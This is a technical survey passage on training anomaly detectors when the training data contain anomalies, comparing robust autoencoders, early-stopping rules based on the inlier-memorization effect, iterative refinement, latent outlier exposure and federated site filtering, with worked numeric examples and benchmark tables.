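In *Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data*, Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues (2019) learn the probability that each cell of a table is corrupted. The model can then replace suspicious cells and keep the rest of the row, as robust PCA does for linear data. They report that it detects and repairs corrupted cells better than several competing methods.

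### When normal operation has several modes

Many plants have more than one normal state. A simple example is the earlier log, which has 950 production records and 50 from a weekly cleaning cycle. Each restriction on the code can fail on this log in a different way.

| Restriction | What can go wrong with several normal modes |
|---|---|
| Robust subspace | With too small a d, production alone determines the subspace and cleaning records get high scores. A larger d also gives anomalies more room. |
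| Gates | A short code may describe only production. The gates of the cleaning records then close, and training ignores them. |
| Gaussian prior | One round cloud has to hold every mode. Refinement may discard the cleaning records, and negative weights then teach the network to rebuild them badly. |
| Learned centre | The centre can fall between the modes, where there are no normal data, so an anomaly there gets a low score. |
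| Two-part mixture | A single narrow component has to represent both production and cleaning. |
| β-divergence | If the network rebuilds cleaning badly at first, those records have little influence on later training. |

The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens, because most define normal data as one class of images or one topic of documents. The network-traffic data are probably more varied, but Nkashama and colleagues do not report results by type of normal traffic. Beggel and colleagues recommend flagging more samples when normal data are varied, which assumes the user knows how varied they are. They consider a single Gaussian reasonable where normal samples resemble one another, as in quality control.

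Lai and colleagues concede that one flat subspace may be too restrictive, even in the latent space. They suggest combining several subspace layers at different scales, but had technical difficulties when they tried it. In the paper on the variational version, they add that learning only the most significant mode may conflict with fairness, since a minority of normal cases could be flagged. The neighbour term of Pantin and Marsala partly addresses this by preserving small groups that a global subspace would distort, but it would also preserve a tight group of repeated attacks.

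## What the network learns first: the inlier-memorization effect

Unlike robust losses and restricted codes, another group of methods can leave the network and its training objective unchanged and rely on the order in which an ordinary network learns. Early in training, the loss usually falls on normal samples before it falls on anomalies, so for a while the network separates the two better than it will once fully trained. *ODIM* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) named this the inlier-memorization effect. Researchers had already seen something similar in classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data, which tend to fit the correctly labelled samples first.

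Kim and colleagues demonstrate the effect on Cardio, a medical dataset with 1,831 samples, 9.6% of them anomalous. They trained a variational autoencoder with a five-number code and plotted the losses of normal samples and anomalies separately after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 500 updates of the weights, each based on a small batch of samples. The two distributions moved apart over the first 40 updates, but by update 500 they overlapped so much that the loss was almost useless for telling anomalies from normal samples.

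Zhang and colleagues show that anomalies in the training data cause the decline in AUROC. When they trained an autoencoder on the shuttle dataset, its AUROC fluctuated and fell while its loss kept improving. When they removed the anomalies, the AUROC no longer fell.

### Why normal samples usually come first

In Wu and colleagues' account of training, an update lowers a sample's loss to the extent that the sample's gradient lines up with the average gradient. *EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to explain why the network learns normal samples first. Normal samples resemble one another, so their gradients point in similar directions and largely determine the average. The gradients of scattered anomalies point in many directions and partly cancel out. Even if an anomaly has the largest gradient in the batch, the update doesn't lower its loss when that gradient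 is at right angles to the average.

The two-axis example, with normal samples at distance 1, anomalies at distance 5 and 5% contamination, shows this in numbers. This time, suppose the network is a single linear layer with no short code, starting with all its weights at zero. It will eventually copy every input and detect nothing. On the way there, samples at distance r on an axis that holds a share p of the data have a squared error of

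r² exp(−4pr²t)

where t is the learning rate times the number of updates. The last column of the table spreads the same anomalies evenly over ten axes.

| t | Normal samples | Anomalies on one axis | Anomalies on ten axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.17 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 0.000011 | 0.000008 | 5.6 |

The scattered anomalies start with 25 times the error of the normal samples, and at t = 1 they have almost 700 times as much. The clustered anomalies also start with a larger error than the normal samples, but the network learns them faster, and by t = 3 their error is smaller. How fast the network learns a group depends on pr², the group's share of the data times its squared distance. For the clustered anomalies, pr² exceeds the normal samples' value once ε passes 1/26, or about 3.8%, the same threshold at which the one-number autoencoder switched axes.

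Anomalies far from the origin therefore weaken the effect, and rescaling the data can help. For a simple linear model with random starting weights, Kim and colleagues prove that the average squared length of a sample's gradient grows with the fourth power of the sample's length, so doubling a sample's length makes its gradient about four times as long. They recommend rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. The usual alternative, giving each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, puts most normal samples near the origin and leaves the anomalies far out, with large gradients. On 30 tabular datasets, their detector reached an average AUROC of 0.790 with 0-to-1 scaling and 0.760 with the usual alternative.

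Zhang and colleagues measured the competing pushes on a dataset called cover, which has 0.96% anomalies. The average anomaly had a longer gradient than the average normal sample throughout training, but early on, the normal samples had the larger total gradient. They also prove a condition that is enough for the average normal loss to fall faster than the average anomalous loss. Let R be the number of normal samples per anomaly, and θ the angle between the two groups' total gradients. The normal samples' total gradient must be longer than that of the anomalies by a factor of more than

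R cos θ + √(R² cos² θ + 2R + 1)

At 5% contamination, R is 19. The factor is about 6.2 if the two gradients are at right angles. It rises to 39 if they point the same way, because what the network learns about normal samples then also helps it fit the anomalies.

### Kim and Kim's theorem

Kim and Kim set out to prove how long the effect lasts and which anomalies it exposes. Their autoencoder has one hidden layer and computes Aφ(Wx), where φ is a fixed activation function. Gradient descent trains the encoder weights W but not the decoder weights A.

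The data form clusters, such as the operating modes of a plant. Every normal sample lies within a distance s of its cluster's centre, and the two closest centres are δ apart. An anomaly is a sample from a cluster with an extra displacement added. It counts as well separated if that displacement is longer than δ + 2s. If δ is 10 and s is 1, the displacement has to exceed 12.

According to the theorem, there are two points in training, T₁ and T₂, such that at every step between them, every normal sample has a lower reconstruction error than every well-separated anomaly. If all the anomalies are well separated, the AUROC on the training set is 1 throughout this period.

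The reasoning is that the network first learns to output roughly the centre of a sample's cluster. This reconstructs a normal sample well, but for an anomaly it leaves an error about as large as the anomaly's displacement from the centre. The network learns how individual samples differ from their centres only later.

According to the theorem, several properties of the data and the starting weights determine the window:

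- It opens earlier if the smallest cluster has more samples.
- It closes later if the smallest cluster is larger or the centres are farther apart.
- It closes earlier if the largest cluster is larger, the clusters are more spread out, or anomalies make up a larger share of any one cluster.
- It also closes earlier if the starting weights reconstruct the cluster centres badly.

Widely spaced centres have a drawback, because they also raise the displacement that an anomaly needs in order to count as well separated.

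However, the published proof does not establish the guarantee, because its conditions contradict one another. It treats an anomaly's displacement as a disturbance to the input and requires that this disturbance move the output by less than δ/2. Because a well-separated anomaly is displaced by more than δ, the bound used in the proof only allows networks that shrink every distance by more than half. But by T₁ the network must also reconstruct all the centres well, so two centres δ apart must have outputs nearly δ apart. The proof's error terms lower both limits in the same proportion, so the conditions can never all hold when the data contain a well-separated anomaly. The theorem is better read as a description of a mechanism, and the evidence for that mechanism has to come from experiments.

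### Simulations

Kim and Kim simulated 2,000 points in two dimensions, in three clusters with centres 16 units apart. Anomalies made up 5% by default and were scattered at random, at least 10 units from every centre. Both layers of the network were trainable. The window in the table is the longest run of epochs, out of 1,000, in which AUROC stayed at 0.9 or above.

| What changed | Window, in epochs | Best AUROC |
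|---|---|---|
| Cluster spread, 4.0 → 1.0 | 193 → 372 | 0.944 → 0.975 |
| Share of anomalies, 25% → 3% | 94 → 391 | 0.929 → 0.968 |
| Largest to smallest cluster, 27:1 → 1:1 | 462 → 596 | not given |
| Starting error on the centres, 0.60 → 0.40 | 362 → 472 | 0.964 → 0.961 |

All four changes lengthened the window, as the theory predicts. Changing the share of anomalies lengthened it most, but the engineer cannot control that share and usually does not know it. Most of the simulated anomalies lie closer to a cluster than the theorem's definition of well separated allows, which may be why none of the best AUROC values in the table reaches 1.

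### Two recommendations and what they add

Kim and Kim make two practical recommendations based on the theory. The first is to train on representations from a large pretrained network, which should make the normal clusters more compact. They used TabPFN for tables and a vision transformer (ViT) for images. The second is to get better starting weights by training for 50 updates and keeping a running average of the weights, which then initializes the real training.

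They applied both to two existing detectors, ODIM and ALTBI, on the 57 datasets of *ADBench*. The original versions already used pretrained representations for images and text, so the only new representation is TabPFN, which replaced the inputs of 11 tabular datasets.

| Version | ALTBI, AUROC | ODIM, AUROC | ALTBI, average precision | ODIM, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.757 | 0.751 | 0.350 | 0.334 |
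| With averaged starting weights | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.349 | 0.332 |
| With averaged weights and TabPFN | 0.766 | 0.757 | 0.352 | 0.322 |

The gains in AUROC are small, and ODIM's average precision fell because of one dataset, shuttle, where TabPFN cut it from 0.949 to 0.302. ALTBI's average precision rose slightly on the same data.

The averaging step is unlikely to have had much effect. Each update keeps 99.9% of the running average, so if the average starts at the random initial weights, as is usual, those weights still make up about 95% of it after 50 updates. Training then restarts close to where it began.

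The input representation can matter much more. ALTBI scored 0.576 on CIFAR-10 with raw pixels and 0.888 with ViT features. But on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, ViT features lowered its score from 0.592 to 0.581. Kim and Kim attribute the drop to normal clusters that were still not compact.

### Choosing when to stop without labels

If the window closes, a detector needs a way to stop inside it without knowing which samples are anomalous.

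ODIM trains a variant of the variational autoencoder and measures how far the losses separate into two humps. Every ten updates, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the losses of a batch of samples and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, which grows as the humps move apart. Training ends when this distance has not reached a new maximum in ten consecutive checks, and ODIM computes the scores with the version of the network that had the largest distance. It repeats this with ten networks and averages the losses.

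On 46 tabular datasets, Kim and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.757 for ODIM and 0.740 for the one-class SVM. ODIM had a larger lead on six image datasets with ViT features, where it reached 0.813 and the best listed competitor reached 0.757. ODIM is also fast because it stops training so early. On the cover dataset, which has 286,048 samples, it took 7.7 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for an isolation forest and almost an hour for Deep SVDD.

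EntropyStop (Huang and colleagues) tracks a single number instead of fitting a mixture. It divides each sample's loss by the total loss, giving shares uᵢ, and computes the entropy −Σ uᵢ log uᵢ. If four samples have equal losses, the entropy is 1.39. If three of the losses fall to a tenth of the fourth, it drops to 0.79. Falling entropy means that a few samples account for more and more of the remaining loss, and training stops when the entropy stops falling. In one example on the Ionosphere dataset, the entropy reached its minimum at iteration 49 of 300, the same iteration at which AUROC peaked.

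GradStop uses gradients to decide when to stop training. From a sample of 400 records, it treats the 20 with the longest gradients as probable anomalies and the 20 with the shortest as probable normal samples. For each group it computes cohesion, the length of the summed gradient divided by the sum of the individual lengths. Cohesion is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Training stops when the probable normal samples no longer have clearly higher cohesion than the probable anomalies and the difference has stopped growing. If, at the start of training, the summed gradients of the two groups point more than 90° apart on average, GradStop discards the training and scores the data with the untrained network.

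Zhang and colleagues tested GradStop on 47 tabular datasets with four detectors. RDP, one of them, learns to predict distances between randomly projected samples.

| Detector | AUROC after full training | AUROC with GradStop | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.502 | 0.648 | 38 |
| Autoencoder | 0.758 | 0.775 | 24 |
| RDP | 0.742 | 0.747 | 22 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.747 | 17 |

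EntropyStop raised the autoencoder to 0.769 in the same comparison. The isolation forest averaged 0.762, and its average rank across the datasets was slightly better than the GradStop autoencoder's.

Most of the autoencoder's gain comes from the check on the start of training, which recognises datasets on which the autoencoder should not be trained at all. Without this check, GradStop reaches 0.760, only 0.002 above full training, so finding the right moment to stop adds little. The autoencoder's design may contribute to this. Its hidden layer has 64 units, which is wider than the input on 40 of the 47 datasets, so on those datasets it has no bottleneck to keep it from copying anomalies.

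The figure of 0.775 is also a best case, because it comes from the default settings, which scored highest of all the settings tried on the same 47 datasets. Averages over groups of those settings ranged from 0.756 to 0.765, close to the result of full training.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that ODIM's stopping rule often picks the wrong update, sometimes one at which the inlier-memorization effect is absent. Their method, ALTBI, is the other detector in Kim and Kim's experiments. It trains for ten ordinary updates and then for 80 more, in which the batch grows by 3% each time and the 8% of samples with the highest losses are excluded. The anomaly score is the average loss over the last 20 updates, so ALTBI does not need a rule for picking the single best update.

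Cho and colleagues designed this method after training on versions of one dataset with 1% to 9% anomalies and finding that the effect was clearer with fewer anomalies. Leaving out the samples with the highest loss is meant to make batches cleaner as training goes on. They prove that the share of anomalies among the samples kept shrinks towards zero, but the proof sets the cut-off at the true average loss of normal samples, which is unknown in practice. The fixed 8% cut has no such guarantee. With 20% contamination, at least 13% of the samples left after that cut would still be anomalies.

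The 8% is a guess about contamination, and Cho and colleagues report that it worked best on the *ADBench* datasets. In Kim and Kim's rerun, ALTBI beat ODIM by only 0.006 in average AUROC, which suggests that a fixed schedule does about as well as a data-driven rule on this benchmark. ALTBI also takes very little computation. On the seven normal days of the SWaT log, it would train on about 42,000 records, or 7% of the total.

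### Where the order of learning misleads

Averaging or a good stopping rule can help when the network separates inliers from anomalies for only part of training, but neither helps if the order in which it learns samples has little to do with whether they are anomalous.

Rare normal modes are the clearest case. In the linear example, a normal mode that holds 5% of the records on its own axis, also at distance 1, takes 19 times as long to learn as a mode that holds the other 95%. The 50 records of the weekly cleaning cycle would therefore keep a high loss for much of the early training. Kim and Kim acknowledge that a network may mistake small clusters for anomalies. A label-free stopping signal cannot correct this mistake, because the cleaning records would produce a second peak in the loss distribution and lower the entropy, as anomalies would. More compact representations may help the network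 learn a small cluster sooner, but the cluster would still have few samples.

Repeated attacks cause the opposite error. The theory treats anomalies as individual departures from normal clusters, so a tight group of attack records would look like another normal cluster, and the network would learn its centre early. Kim and Kim's simulations do not test this because they scatter the anomalies uniformly. The clustered column in the linear example suggests that the network can even learn such a group faster than the normal samples. A stopping rule would then have to rely only on the anomalies' larger starting error.

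The theorem does not cover anomalies close to normal data, because their displacement is too short. From the first update, the network may reconstruct these anomalies as accurately as normal samples. The original ALTBI scored below chance on five of the 57 *ADBench* datasets, including Wilt (AUROC 0.349) and vertebral (0.385). ODIM did about equally badly on both, so the choice of stopping point is probably not the cause.

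Stopping early can also reduce accuracy when the training data contain no anomalies. When Huang and colleagues removed the anomalies from two datasets before training, an autoencoder's AUROC rose steadily until training converged. An engineer with a clean log would lose some of that improvement by stopping at an early dip in entropy.

Most of the results above are transductive, meaning the network scores the same records it was trained on. They do not show how well an under-trained network scores new records, for which a more complete model of normal operation may be more useful. An engineer who needs such a model can use the early losses to find and remove suspect records, then fully train a new network on the rest.

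## Removing, down-weighting or relabelling suspected anomalies

Many methods use the losses of a half-trained network to identify suspect records, then change how training treats them. Most of these methods train a detector on the contaminated data, score the training records with it, change how they treat the highest scorers, and repeat the process. Some discard the suspects, some give them less weight, and some relabel them as anomalies and train the network to score them high.

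*Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) describes the simplest form of removal, applied to photographs of manufactured parts. A pretrained network converts the images to features, and a one-class detector trains on those features and then scores them. After the highest-scoring images are removed, a second detector trains on the rest. This assumes that most parts are sound, and that the first detector still scores defective parts higher than good ones even though it trained on both.

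### One round with ten records

In a small example, a detector trains on ten records with one reading each and scores each record by its distance from the average training reading. Eight records are normal, and the other two, with readings of 9 and 14, come from an attack. The attack records raise the average from 3.5 to 5.1. The loop discards the two records with the highest scores and retrains on the other eight.

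| Reading | Truth | First score | Discarded | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 4.1 | yes | 3.5 |
| 2 | normal | 3.1 | no | 2.5 |
| 3 (two records) | normal | 2.1 | no | 1.5 |
| 4 (two records) | normal | 1.1 | no | 0.5 |
| 5 | normal | 0.1 | no | 0.5 |
| 6 | normal | 0.9 | no | 1.5 |
| 9 | attack | 3.9 | no | 4.5 |
| 14 | attack | 8.9 | yes | 9.5 |

The round discards a normal record and keeps an attack record, but it still helps, because without the 14 the average falls to 4.5 and the 9 outscores the 1. If the next round scores all ten records again, it discards the 9 and the 14 and restores the 1, and the average falls to 3.5. If discarding is permanent, the next round scores only the remaining eight records and removes the 9 and the harmless 2. Later rounds would then delete only normal records, so a loop with permanent discarding needs a limit on the number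 of rounds.

### When the loop confirms its own mistakes

Now suppose that five production records read 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, two records from a cleaning cycle read 0 and 1, and three attack records read 8, 8 and 9. The average is again 5.1. The cleaning records have the highest scores, 5.1 and 4.1, followed by the 9 with 3.9. The loop discards these three, and the average rises to about 5.9. The scores of the cleaning records then rise to 5.9 and 4.9, while those of the attack records fall to 3.1 for the 9 and 2.1 for each 8.

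Every later round scores all ten records again but discards the same three. An unchanging set of suspects is a common signal to stop, but here the set is wrong. Retraining can correct a few errors when the first ranking is mostly right, as in the table, but it strengthens the error when that ranking treats a rare normal mode as more anomalous than the attacks.

### Discarding by reconstruction error

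Xia, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Discriminative Reconstructions for Unsupervised Outlier Removal*, wanted to clean up the results of image searches, where a query for "clownfish" also returns irrelevant pictures. Their autoencoder alternates between two steps:

1. Sort the reconstruction errors and find the cutoff that splits them into the two tightest groups. The criterion, h, is the variation within the two groups divided by the total variation, and the best cutoff makes h as small as possible. Images above the cutoff count as anomalies.
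2. Update the network to lower the average error of the images labelled normal, plus 0.1 times h. The second term pushes the two groups of errors apart.

The method sets the cutoff from the errors, so the user need not supply a contamination ratio. At the start, however, the weights are random, so the labels are little better than guesses. The images labelled normal therefore contain about the same share of anomalies as the whole set, and the first updates amount to blind training. The method depends on the network fitting normal samples first.

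Xia and colleagues checked this on 1,981 images of car wheels mixed with an equal number of random other images. The updates favoured the car wheels until training converged, and still did when 70% of the images were irrelevant. But the irrelevant images varied widely, which makes them easier to resist than repeated copies of one attack.

The cutoff rule can miss anomalies, as it does with the ten records in the table. The squared first score of the 14 is about 79 and the next highest is about 17, so the rule flags only the 14. After retraining without the 14, the rule again flags only that record. The labels have not changed, so the loop stops with the 9 still in the training set, which is another case of masking.

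### A vote of several detectors

*Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (Yoon, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single detector with K one-class classifiers, each trained on a separate, randomly chosen part of the training data. Every classifier scores the whole training set and flags a fixed percentage of it. A sample stays only if no classifier flags it. The network that produces the features is then trained on the remaining samples, and the process repeats until that network's loss stops improving.

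Because the parts do not overlap, a lone anomaly is in the training data of only one classifier, so the others cannot have learned it. This protection fails when anomalies repeat. If the 900 records of the 15-minute valve attack are split randomly among five parts, each classifier trains on about 180 of them.

The vote also removes many normal samples. Yoon and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with 6% anomalies, when the vote caught 80% of the anomalies, only 28.2% of the discarded images were anomalies. In a training set of 10,000 images, the vote would discard about 1,700 images to remove 480 anomalies. This would reduce the share of anomalies from 6% to about 1.4%, but would also remove 13% of the normal images.

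Yoon and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider it critical to keep true anomalies out. With 10% anomalies on CIFAR-10, their method's AUROC was 0.063 higher than that of the leading one-class classifier. On MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs, 10% contamination lowered their method's AUROC by less than 0.01 and that of the best existing classifier by more than 0.06.

### Two autoencoders that select for each other

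*RCA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) selects samples within each training batch. It trains two autoencoders that start from different random weights. In every batch, each autoencoder picks the samples it reconstructs with the lowest error, and the other one trains on them. At first both pick the whole batch. The share they pick then shrinks steadily to 1 − ε, where ε is the assumed anomaly ratio, so with a ratio of 5% and batches of 100, each autoencoder ends up training on 95 samples per batch. A sample discarded from one batch can still be picked in a later one.

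Liu and colleagues argue that a single autoencoder trained only on its own easiest samples may converge too quickly and overfit. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, and exchanging their selected samples keeps either from training only on its own choices. This helps against errors caused by the random starting weights, but in the cleaning-cycle example the error comes from the data, so both networks would probably make it.

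Liu and colleagues prove that normal samples have lower losses than anomalies, but the proof assumes that each sample's loss is strongly convex in the network's weights. They call this perhaps their strongest assumption, and deep networks do not satisfy it.

On 18 tabular datasets, the pair had a higher AUROC than a plain autoencoder on 15. Its mean AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.826 for the plain autoencoder and 0.855 for the isolation forest, which won on eight datasets. The pair also averages its errors over many passes in which random units are switched off, so sample selection alone does not explain its lead over the plain autoencoder.

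### Weights that need no ratio

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, avoid the choice between keeping and discarding. After each round of training, every sample gets a weight for the next round based on its anomaly score s:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(a(s − m))), with a = 4 / min(m − s_min, s_max − m)

Here m is the median score, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores. The training loss multiplies each sample's loss by its weight.

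For the first scores in the table, m is 2.1 and a is 2. The reading of 14 gets a weight of almost zero, the normal reading of 1 gets 0.018 and the 9 gets 0.027. The readings of 3 get 0.5, and the 5 gets 0.98. The weighted average is 4.34, which is closer to the true value of 3.5 than the 4.5 obtained by discarding two records.

The formula needs no contamination ratio because it uses the median score instead. A sample with the median score gets a weight of 0.5, so about half of the training set gets a weight of 0.5 or less, whether the set contains 30% anomalies or none. This does little harm when normal records are alike, but records from the weekly cleaning cycle, which score high at first, would have almost no influence on training.

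Kim and colleagues added the weights to Deep SVDD, to an autoencoder and to a normalizing flow, a network that computes the probability density of each sample.

| Data and contamination | Deep SVDD, AUROC | Normalizing flow | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 31.6% | 0.682 → 0.807 | 0.723 → 0.743 | 0.620 → 0.702 |
| Cardio, 9.6% | 0.645 → 0.853 | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.707 → 0.687 |
| Thyroid, 2.5% | 0.783 → 0.867 | 0.963 → 0.973 | 0.921 → 0.953 |
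| Satimage-2, 1.2% | 0.867 → 0.976 | 0.997 → 0.998 | 0.886 → 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 0.684 → 0.706 | 0.872 → 0.874 | 0.719 → 0.719 |

Most of the large gains come from Deep SVDD on tabular data, where its initial performance was low. On images, the weights hardly change the results. Performance also fluctuates from round to round, so the choice of the final round matters. Kim and colleagues pick the round in which the fewest samples moved from one half of the ranking to the other. On average, this rule achieved 58.7% of the gain the best round would have given.

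On nearly clean data, with 0.1% anomalies, the weights improved AUROC in 13 of 21 comparisons but lowered it from 0.967 to 0.940 for the autoencoder on the thyroid data.

### Latent outlier exposure: suspects as counterexamples

Discarding a suspected anomaly loses information if it really is one. An earlier technique, outlier exposure, trains detectors on artificial anomalies with known labels. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) instead use the anomalies hidden in the training data and guess their labels during training.

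Their method needs two losses that share one network. The normal loss Lₙ is low for samples that look normal, and the anomaly loss Lₐ does the opposite. For Deep SVDD, where d is the distance from the centre, Lₙ = d² and Lₐ = 1/d², the same pair as in Deep SAD. With yᵢ = 1 for samples labelled anomalous and 0 for the rest, the objective is

minimise Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ) Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢ Lₐ(xᵢ)] subject to Σᵢ yᵢ = αN

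over the network's weights and the labels together. N is the number of training samples, and α is the contamination ratio that the user assumes. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the network fixed and choose the best labels. Changing a label from 0 to 1 changes the total by Lₐ − Lₙ, so the best choice labels the αN samples with the largest Lₙ − Lₐ as anomalous.
2. Hold the labels fixed and take one gradient step on the weights.

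Neither step raises the objective if the gradient step is small enough, so training settles in a local optimum, which may include wrong labels. In practice, Qiu and colleagues apply the quota to each batch, so some records are marked as suspects even in a batch without anomalies. They score new records with Lₙ alone, since future anomalies may differ from those hidden in the training data.

The quota prevents a useless solution in which the Deep SVDD version labels every sample anomalous and pushes them all far from the centre, where 1/d² is close to zero.

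Wrong labels do more harm in latent outlier exposure than in a method that discards suspects. In the table of ten records, discarding the normal 1 allowed its score to fall after retraining. Latent outlier exposure would train the network to give that record a high score, which makes the same label more likely in the next step. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a soft version, in which suspects get y = 0.5 and contribute the average of both losses. With the Deep SVDD losses, this average is (d² + 1/d²)/2, which is lowest at d = 1, so training pushes a suspect away from the centre if d < 1 and pulls it inwards if d > 1.

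The main experiments used NeuTraL AD, one of the detectors from the network-traffic comparison, with α set to the true ratio. The refinement column shows results for the researchers' own version of Yoon and colleagues' approach. All figures are AUROC.

| Data and contamination | Clean training | Blind | Refinement | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.957 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
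| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.947 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| MVTec AD, 10% | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| MVTec AD, 20% | 0.974 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Walkway video, 10% | not given | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| Walkway video, 20% | not given | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
| Walkway video, 30% | not given | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, latent outlier exposure recovers most of the performance lost to contamination. On the surveillance video, hard labels do much worse than blind training, scoring 0.16 lower at 20% contamination. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the anomalies may form tight groups that the network learns early, and training with hard labels would then push the network against normal frames. Soft labels beat blind training in every row.

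Qiu and colleagues also tested 30 tabular datasets at 10% contamination. With NeuTraL AD, average F1 across the datasets was 0.406 for blind training, 0.566 for refinement, 0.646 for hard labels and 0.670 for soft labels. These differences are large, but the hidden anomalies were noisy copies of anomalies from the test set, which favours a method that learns from them. Hard labels also did worse than blind training on four of the datasets.

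Results on the optdigits dataset show how much the early guesses matter. The soft version's F1 averaged 0.591 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.482. A spread that large is possible only if some runs scored near 1 and others near 0. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the random split of the data.

### Filters based on the first few epochs

Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning of Deep Time Series Anomaly Detection Models*, go through the loop once. They train a detector for ten trial epochs and record each time-series window's average loss and the standard deviation of its epoch-to-epoch changes in loss. They discard every window in the top 20% on either measure and retrain from scratch on the rest. The 20% is meant as an upper bound on contamination, so the user does not need to know the exact ratio.

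They tested the filter on SWaT, WADI and other datasets after adding attack windows to the clean training sets. The table shows the share of those windows that the filter caught with an LSTM autoencoder as the detector.

| Data and contamination | High average loss | Unsteady loss | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 6% | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| SWaT, 20% | 43% | 85% | 94% |
| WADI, 6% | 42% | 79% | 82% |
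| WADI, 20% | 21% | 87% | 88% |

At 20% contamination on WADI, the fifth of the windows with the highest average loss contained 21% of the attack windows, about what a random choice would catch. Fluctuations in the loss still identified most of the attack windows. On SWaT at 20% contamination, the combined filter would leave about 12 of every 200 attack windows, reducing contamination to about 2%.

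The filter did not work for DAGMM or Deep SVDD. Li and colleagues explain that DAGMM fits the data too loosely for its losses to be informative, and that Deep SVDD pulls every sample smoothly towards the centre, so all the loss curves look alike.

Masakuna and colleagues avoid this problem by cleaning the data with an autoencoder in a separate step, after which any detector can train on the result. They measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs a record by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the record and its reconstruction point in the same direction. They compute it for each of the first ten training iterations and summarise each record by the standard deviation of the changes between iterations. This is nearly the same as Li and colleagues' unsteadiness, with similarity in place of loss. An isolation forest then flags unusual values, and the method deletes those records.

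Across eight detectors and ten datasets, Masakuna and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.2% in F1 and 7.3% in accuracy. LOF's average F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while the plain autoencoder's rose by only 0.02, with no change on five of the datasets. Cleaning helped most where contamination had nearly destroyed the detector's performance, which fits the SWaT results for neighbour-based methods.

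The method has trouble telling the classes apart above about 23% contamination. Cosine similarity also does not depend on a record's magnitude. In the valve-and-flow plant, the impossible record (30, 60) has a similarity of 1 with every reconstruction on the positive half of the learned line, so this filter could not detect it.

### Dropping whole sites

Contamination often comes from a few sources. If an intruder has compromised some of the devices on a network, for example, most gateways still record only normal traffic. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) uses this concentration in federated learning, where each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a server, which averages them.

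After some initial rounds, the server measures how far each site's model has moved from the previous shared model. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to these distances to split the sites into two groups, then updates the shared model using only the group with the smaller average distance. The detector is Deep SVDD. The table shows F1 for 100 simulated sites with 10% contamination overall. Attack traffic makes up half of the data at each compromised site, so about 20 sites are compromised.

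| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, one central model | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Blind, one central model | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Latent outlier exposure, soft labels | 0.916 | 0.742 | 0.586 |
| Federated, all sites | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Federated, suspect sites dropped | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

Averaging over sites helps on two of the three datasets, and dropping suspect sites helps on all three. Latent outlier exposure does slightly worse than blind training, contrary to the results of Qiu and colleagues. Two details weaken this comparison. Kamiguchi and Nishio describe latent outlier exposure as generating artificial anomalies, which the original method does not do, so their version may differ. They also report each run's best test-set F1 at any point in training, which favours methods whose performance peaks briefly and then drops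 sharply, as blind Deep SVDD's did.

The normal traffic at all 100 sites came from the same pool, so only compromised sites had unusual data. Normal traffic differs between real sites, and a plant with an uncommon but legitimate process would also train a model unlike the others, so the server might exclude it. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave this case to future work.

### Correcting scores after training

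Sometimes nobody can retrain the detector, for example because a vendor supplies it without its training data. Patra and Ben Taieb's method for this case, EPHAD, leaves the detector alone and adds outside evidence to its scores:

new normality score = s(x) + T(x)/β

Here s(x) is the detector's normality score, which is higher for more normal samples. T(x) is the evidence that x is normal, and a smaller β gives this evidence more influence. For photographs, T comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, which compares the picture with phrases describing a normal and a damaged product. For tables, T comes from LOF or an isolation forest applied to the test data.

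The plant's maintenance calendar could also supply evidence. Let T be 1 for records made during a scheduled cleaning and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.5. A cleaning record with a reconstruction error of 4 has a normality score of −4, which the evidence raises to −2, so an attack record with an error of 3 now ranks as more anomalous. The evidence can shift a score by at most 2, so a cleaning record with an error of 25 would still rank as more anomalous than the attack record. The method works only if the scales of s and T match.

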